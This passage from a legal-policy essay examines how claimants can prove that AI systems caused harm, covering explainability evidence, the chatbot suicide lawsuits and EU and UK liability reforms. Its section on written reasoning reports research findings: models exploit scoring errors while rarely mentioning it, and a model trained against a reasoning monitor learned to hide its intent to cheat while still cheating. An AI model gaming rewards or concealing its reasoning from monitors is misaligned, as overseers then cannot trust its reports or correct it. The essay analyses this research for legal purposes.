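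This may not matter much when a developer is looking for bugs, since it has every reason to choose the most informative method. In a dispute, Bordt and colleagues point out, the party providing the explanation can choose a method and settings that suit its case, and the other side may be unable to tell. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues had already gone further in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building a model that predicted reoffending from race alone in real cases. The model did not use race on the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP generate, so their explanations could hide its reliance on race.

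Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) strengthened the objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proving that for sufficiently complex models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond to a change in the input. They found that repeatedly running the model can work better once the question is clearly defined, which favours replay over attribution as evidence of causation.

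Attribution is still useful for finding something to test. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) used it on models that appeared to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Attribution highlighted text markers near the edges of the images, well away from the lungs, and the researchers then altered the images to check whether such details affected the result. A claimant's expert could do the same. English procedure offers some protection against selective use, since an expert owes an overriding duty to the court and must summarise the range of opinion on a disputed point. The other side should ask which methods the expert tried and what each one produced.

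### Tracing the computation

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to get closer to what the model computes. A language model's internal units are hard to interpret individually because the model spreads each idea over many units and uses each unit for many ideas. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. The substitute's components, called features, often correspond to recognisable ideas. For one prompt at a time, the researchers mapped which features influenced other features and the final answer. They checked each map by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

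Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin, and they found features for Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a list of influential words, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the answer changed as predicted.

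But the substitute leaves a lot out. In tests on a smaller model, the best version matched the original model's next word or word fragment on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. Anthropic said it took a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words, while a claim about a chatbot may involve months of conversation. The expert would also need the model's internal files, which a claimant may have to get through a confidentiality ring.

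An English court could hear such evidence, but the expert would have to defend the method. In Kennedy v Cordia (2016), a Scottish appeal, the Supreme Court required expert evidence to rest on a reliable body of knowledge or experience. A map might meet that standard if it holds up under several interventions on the claimant's own input, but a judge should probably give it little weight if nobody has tested it on the original model.

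### The model's own written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a judge has reason to be cautious about treating that text as a witness's account. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the textbook method of carrying the one.

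In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested the reasoning that models write before they answer, rather than explanations given afterwards. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggestion from a professor or an answer hidden in the question's data. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In a further experiment, models learned to exploit errors in their scoring in more than 99% of cases, but in five of six settings they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

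A model's failure to mention a hint in its reasoning is weak evidence that it did not rely on the hint. Suppose an expert initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model relied on it. If models mention the hints they use 25% of the time and never mention hints they do not use, the lack of a mention lowers that chance only to about 43%. Reasoning that openly mentions an improper shortcut is more useful to a claimant, though an expert should still remove the shortcut and rerun the case.

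The omissions may be less common in harder tasks. The evaluation group METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), replaced simple hints with clues that took work to decode. The models then nearly always wrote out the decoding steps, apparently because they could not decode the clues otherwise. A long calculation in a log may therefore be good evidence of how a model reached its answer, while a simple bias can influence the answer without appearing in the text.

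Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of why it acted. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. After enough training, the model hid its intent and kept cheating. In October 2026, Google described a similar result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A claimant should therefore ask whether the developer penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, and should request the original text of that reasoning, because some companies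 show users only a summary.

### The chatbot suits

Recent American suits over chatbots and suicide depend mostly on transcripts and the companies' choices. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In their complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, they allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated Adam's most harmful thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

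The family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. Logs could confirm or disprove this. An amended complaint alleges that OpenAI had relaxed its instructions for such conversations. If these allegations are true, the family does not need to explain any sentence that the model wrote. An expert could test the effect of the relaxed instructions by rerunning the chats under the older ones, but the comparison becomes less reliable after the first changed reply, because Adam wrote his later messages in response to what ChatGPT actually told him.

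OpenAI relies on the same transcripts. It said in a November 2025 filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. It also pointed to his messages saying that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used the chatbot, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal and later said that the family wanted only selected parts to stay sealed (OpenAI, 2025). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend on causation. Neither circuit tracing nor a rerun can show what a distressed teenager would have done after a different conversation.

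Transcripts can also mislead when there is nothing to compare them with. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. The family also says that he had mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, so an expert would want to know how often the same model uses those words with other people who ask about Stoicism.

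Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported on 1 December that Judge Ethan Schulman is coordinating 33 cases in San Francisco, including the Raine and Habib cases. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law, while the families say it is a defectively designed product. In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the litigation could last for years and that lawyers expected at least 50 suits.

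No court appears to have found that ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. In a related federal case, Lyons v OpenAI, Judge Seeborg refused in April 2026 to pause the claim while a state case went ahead (Daily Journal, 2026), but he did not decide who was responsible. In Garcia v Character Technologies (2025), which also concerned a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about a different chatbot's design to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October 2026, but these too contain only allegations for now. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share large identical passages, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

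## Who loses when proof runs out: presumptions and other reforms

When nobody can rerun the model and the other evidence is evenly balanced, the claimant loses, because the claimant has the burden of proof. Legislators can change that result with a rebuttable presumption, which requires the court to treat a point as proved once the claimant shows certain other facts, unless the defendant disproves it. How much this helps the claimant depends on whether the court presumes fault, defect or causation.

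Suppose the infant's family say that the cleaning robot's manufacturer carelessly trained it on too few images of crawling infants. If the court presumed fault, the manufacturer would have to prove that it had trained the robot with reasonable care. If the court presumed only causation, the family would still have to prove the carelessness, and the manufacturer would have to prove that better training would not have prevented the injury. If the court presumed a defect, the manufacturer would have to prove that the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and evidence of its care would not be enough.

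The European Parliament asked for a presumption of fault in October 2020. Under its draft regulation, the operator of an ordinary AI system would have been liable unless it proved it was not at fault, for instance by showing it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed every update. The European Commission's proposal two years later was more cautious.

### Article 4 of the withdrawn directive

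Article 4 of the AI Liability Directive, the Commission's September 2022 proposal on fault-based claims, split causation into two links, one from the defendant's fault to the system's output and the other from the output to the damage. The court would have presumed only the link between the fault and the output, which is the one that opacity hides, and only on three conditions:

- The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
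- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the output.
- The output had caused the damage.

Article 4's presumption would have been useful in the training example, where an expert would have to train new models to test causation. It would have moved the cost of that training to the manufacturer, which has the data and the computers. The manufacturer could have rebutted the presumption by training a corrected model and showing that it still steered the robot into the infant.

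But the family would generally have had to prove the breach first, unless the manufacturer had disobeyed a disclosure order. If the robot counted as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, only certain breaches by its provider would have qualified, such as failures involving training data, human oversight or accuracy, or a failure to correct known problems. A manufacturer that had followed every standard and tested the robot thoroughly would probably have won without having to rebut anything.

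For a high-risk system, the presumption also would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For any other system, it would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also told members of the Parliament that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, since each country would have implemented it differently. Axel Voss, the German member steering the proposal through the Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. He argued that it would leave legal uncertainty that would benefit only the largest technology companies.

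Voss's objection is strongest for harms that product liability does not cover. The 2024 Product Liability Directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover a job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment system, or a business that loses money because of an AI system's error. Article 4 could have helped some of these claimants with causation, but they would still have needed to show that somebody was at fault.

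### Article 10 of the 2024 Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the 2024 Directive into national law. Article 10 keeps the general rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. It then lists situations in which the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both.

Apart from cases where the defendant refuses to disclose evidence, the court must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. It must also do so if an obvious malfunction causes damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances, such as when a glass bottle explodes. A robot that injures an infant while cleaning has probably obviously malfunctioned, so the family would get much the same result as under the English decisions in Ide and Baker. If the claimant establishes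 a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

A missed tumour is a harder case, because a diagnostic tool known to be fallible has not obviously malfunctioned when it misses one. The patient would need Article 10's broadest presumption. It applies if, despite disclosure, she faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and she shows that what she cannot prove is likely. The Directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty and say that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove.

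Claimants have to prove less under the final text than under the Commission's 2022 draft. The equivalent rule in the draft also required them to show that the product had contributed to the damage, according to Hogan Lovells' *Rebuttable presumptions of fact under the EU Commission's recent Product Liability Directive proposal*. The final version dropped that condition.

How much the presumption helps a claimant depends on what "likely" means. A German judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact to treat it as proved, so a claimant there gains a lot if a likelihood is enough. A claimant may gain nothing in a court that already decides on the balance of probabilities. If "likely" means more likely than not, a patient who shows that a defect is likely has already proved it by the ordinary standard and does not need a presumption. Courts in Ireland may have to settle the point, because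 they use the balance of probabilities. If the evidence in an Irish case suggested a 40% chance that the tool was defective, the presumption would change the outcome only if the judge was willing to call 40% "likely".

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, or dispute that the claimant's difficulties are excessive, without explaining the model. The tool's developer could produce results from thousands of similar scans to show that the tool performed as people were entitled to expect, or rerun the patient's scan to show that the hospital had cropped the image. It could also admit the defect but prove, as under the 1987 Act, that nobody could have discovered it at the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

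A presumption cannot settle how well an AI system should behave. Duffourc observes, in the abstract reproduced by Legal Theory Blog, that the law can hold people and companies to standards of behavior but has none for products. Until courts develop such standards, a developer trying to rebut a presumed defect will not know what error rate it has to justify.

### The Law Commission's 2026 proposal

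The Law Commission has found a similar problem in the 1987 Act. The few reported cases suggest that claimants may struggle to prove defect and causation, especially where the technology is complex. Its consultation paper of 8 October 2026 provisionally proposes that, where there are "exceptional evidential difficulties", the court should presume a defect unless the defendant disproves it. It also proposes a way for the two sides to share the risk in those cases. The proposals would extend the Act to software and AI systems, however the supplier delivers them. A patient harmed by a chatbot's wrong answer could then sue the chatbot's producer without proving carelessness.

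"Exceptional" sounds narrower than the Directive's "excessive". A difficulty is excessive if it is too much for the claimant to overcome, even if every other claimant faces it too, but in ordinary English it is exceptional only if most claimants do not face it. Since opacity is normal in modern AI, a developer could argue that a claimant who cannot explain a model's output faces no exceptional difficulty. The claimant would reply that the right comparison is with product claims in general, most of which concern products such as handlebars and heaters. The claimant's reading seems better, given that the review exists partly because of AI, but it would be safer for the Commission to write it into the statute.

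The injured infant's family may not need the presumption, since they already have a good claim under the Act. It would matter more to the patient with the missed tumour. However, the Commission's list of key proposals includes a presumption of defect but not of causation, and it is hard to prove what an unidentified defect caused. She might have to show that a tool as safe as people are entitled to expect would have found her tumour, perhaps by having an expert run her scan through rival products.

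Risk sharing would depart further from the usual English approach, which awards a claimant full damages or nothing. The House of Lords tried a form of it in Barker v Corus (2006), when it held that each employer who had exposed a worker to asbestos should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma within months, because insolvent employers' shares of the damages went unpaid.

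An AI claim against a single solvent developer would not have that drawback. Suppose the patient's damages are £200,000 and the mechanism lets the developer either try to rebut the presumption or accept it and pay half. Experts would cost the developer £60,000. If it has a 40% chance of rebutting the presumption, contesting the claim would cost £180,000 on average (£60,000 for the experts plus a 60% chance of paying £200,000), while accepting the presumption would cost £100,000. Contesting is cheaper only if the chance of success is above 80%, so a developer with good logs and test results would tend to fight, while one with poor records would tend to settle.

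Reducing damages when proof is uncertain rewards a developer for making fault or defect harder to prove. A company that kept no logs might pay half the damages when full records would have proved the whole claim. The law could prevent this by refusing the reduction to a defendant that should have kept the missing records. Half damages are also difficult to justify in any individual case, because they are too low if the patient's tool was defective and too high if it was not.

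None of this is law yet. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. The government and Parliament would then have to act on them.

### Making someone pay without proof of fault or defect

Another approach is strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness or a defect. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study by Andrea Bertolini for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, criticised the Commission's reliance on fault and presumptions and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. A single operator, the business that controls the system and profits from it, would be liable to the victim and could later seek contributions from other companies. A patient would need to show only that the system had harmed her.

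This works well for a hospital or a delivery company, but the operator of a household robot is the consumer, so the infant's claim would normally be against a parent. The Parliament's 2020 draft addressed this problem by also recognising a "backend" operator, a company that continues to control the technology by supplying data and essential support. A manufacturer that regularly updates the robot would probably qualify. The draft also required operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance, and capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million.

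Great Britain already has a similar rule for self-driving vehicles. Under section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people it injures. The injured people need not show that the software was defective or the manufacturer careless, but they must show that the vehicle was driving itself and caused the accident, and they may need the vehicle's log to do so. The insurer can reduce the payment if the injured person was partly to blame.

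The proof problem returns when the insurer tries to get its money back. Section 5 allows it to claim from anyone who would have been liable to the injured person, such as the manufacturer, but the insurer must prove the carelessness or defect that the injured person did not have to prove. Bevan (2019), in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, drew this distinction between the victims' claims and the insurers' "secondary claims", and agreed that the 1987 Act's treatment of defective vehicle software needed review. If the software reached the car by download, the manufacturer could argue that the 1987 Act does not cover it.

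An insurer is much better placed than an injured pedestrian to prove a defect. It can afford experts, and it may have paid for dozens of accidents involving the same software, which could reveal a pattern that no single accident would. If it still cannot prove a defect, its policyholders bear the cost through their premiums. The manufacturer then pays nothing directly, although it may lose customers if its cars become expensive to insure.

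### The robot under each regime

The table covers a case in which the infant's family can show that the robot caused the injury in normal use, but nobody can explain why. The last two rows show what would happen if rules that do not currently apply to household robots were extended to them.

| Regime | What the family must still prove | What the court presumes | Who pays if they succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
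| Negligence today | That the manufacturer was careless and that this caused the injury | Nothing, though it may infer carelessness from the accident | The manufacturer |
| The 1987 Act today | A defect, which the court can infer from the accident | Nothing | The manufacturer or importer |
| Article 4 of the withdrawn directive | A relevant breach of duty, and a reasonable likelihood that it influenced the robot | That the breach led to the robot's output | The manufacturer |
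| Article 10 of the 2024 Directive | That the malfunction was obvious | A defect | The manufacturer, or the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| The Law Commission's 2026 proposal | Exceptional difficulty in proving a defect | A defect | The producer, possibly for only part of the damages |
| Strict liability for operators | Nothing more | Nothing, because fault and defect are irrelevant | The operator, which might be a parent or the company that runs the robot's software |
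| An insurer-first rule | That the robot was insured and acting autonomously | Nothing, because fault and defect are irrelevant | The owner's insurer, which may then try to recover from the manufacturer |

For this accident, the choice between fault and strict liability matters more than the presumptions. Carelessness is the hardest thing for the family to prove, and they must prove it under both negligence law and Article 4. The presumptions in Article 10 and the 2026 proposal would matter more where an error is not obviously a defect.

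### If the defendant cannot explain the system either

Presumptions usually favour the side that lacks information over the side that has it. Developers can object that this reasoning doesn't fit opaque AI systems, because a model's maker may understand a particular output no better than the person it harmed. If so, requiring the maker to disprove a defect would be as unfair as requiring the claimant to prove one.

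The objection is right that the manufacturer cannot explain the robot's behavior, but it overstates what a defendant needs to show. A manufacturer can rerun the robot's software, compare it with earlier versions and check for tampering, usually for much less than it would cost the family. It also decided how much to test the robot and what to record. If the evidence is still evenly balanced, someone has to bear the loss, and the manufacturer chose to sell a machine it could not explain. Unlike an injured infant, it can insure against the risk and spread the cost over every robot it sells.

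That reply is weaker when the defendant is not the developer. A small firm that builds a medical product on another company's general-purpose model may have no access to the model's training data or internal files. The 2024 Directive lets the injured person sue the maker of a defective component, including software, as well as the maker of the finished product. But a firm that is sued alone has to recover what it pays from its supplier, and its contract may make that difficult.

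The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, addressed this imbalance in September in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee also found that gaps between regulators would leave some people without redress, and it treated opacity as one reason AI makes harm more likely.

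The committee called for responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and organisations that use AI, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026). If Parliament let injured people sue for breach of those duties, the infant's family could point to a specific precaution that the manufacturer had skipped, which they cannot do in a negligence claim. They would still have to prove that the precaution would have prevented the injury.

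The government's two-month response period ended in mid-November. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated AI bill the committee wants. Any new duties on developers may therefore arrive later than the Law Commission's reforms.

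### The effect on innovation

Businesses also object that easier claims would discourage useful products. Freshfields' *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project* recounts that the law firm told the Law Commission that "overly dramatic, pro-claimant reforms" would burden businesses and make the UK less attractive for investment. The review has to take this seriously, since the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) make the promotion of innovation a consideration. They also note that clear rules let insurers price the risks of new technology, which gives businesses and consumers more confidence in it.

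Research on medical devices gives each side some support. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that American states that limited healthcare providers' liability later had fewer patents for medical devices. They suggested that doctors who face lawsuits want safer equipment, so liability creates a market for it. But their *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) found that patenting of new medical implants fell when the companies supplying plastics for them faced a sharply higher risk of being sued around 1990, apparently because some suppliers withdrew from that market.

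The companies that supply general-purpose AI models are like those plastics makers, because many other businesses depend on them. A developer facing greater liability might refuse to let medical firms use its model. The comparison is imperfect, since implants were a tiny market for the plastics companies and healthcare is a large one for AI developers. Still, this risk is a reason to be more careful about extending liability up the supply chain than about helping a patient prove a defect in the finished product.

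British ministers do not seem to find the innovation argument decisive. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the October 2026 budget promised a consultation in 2027 on insecure technology and on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Law Commission's review. The government has not said whether it is considering civil claims, statutory duties on software companies or both.
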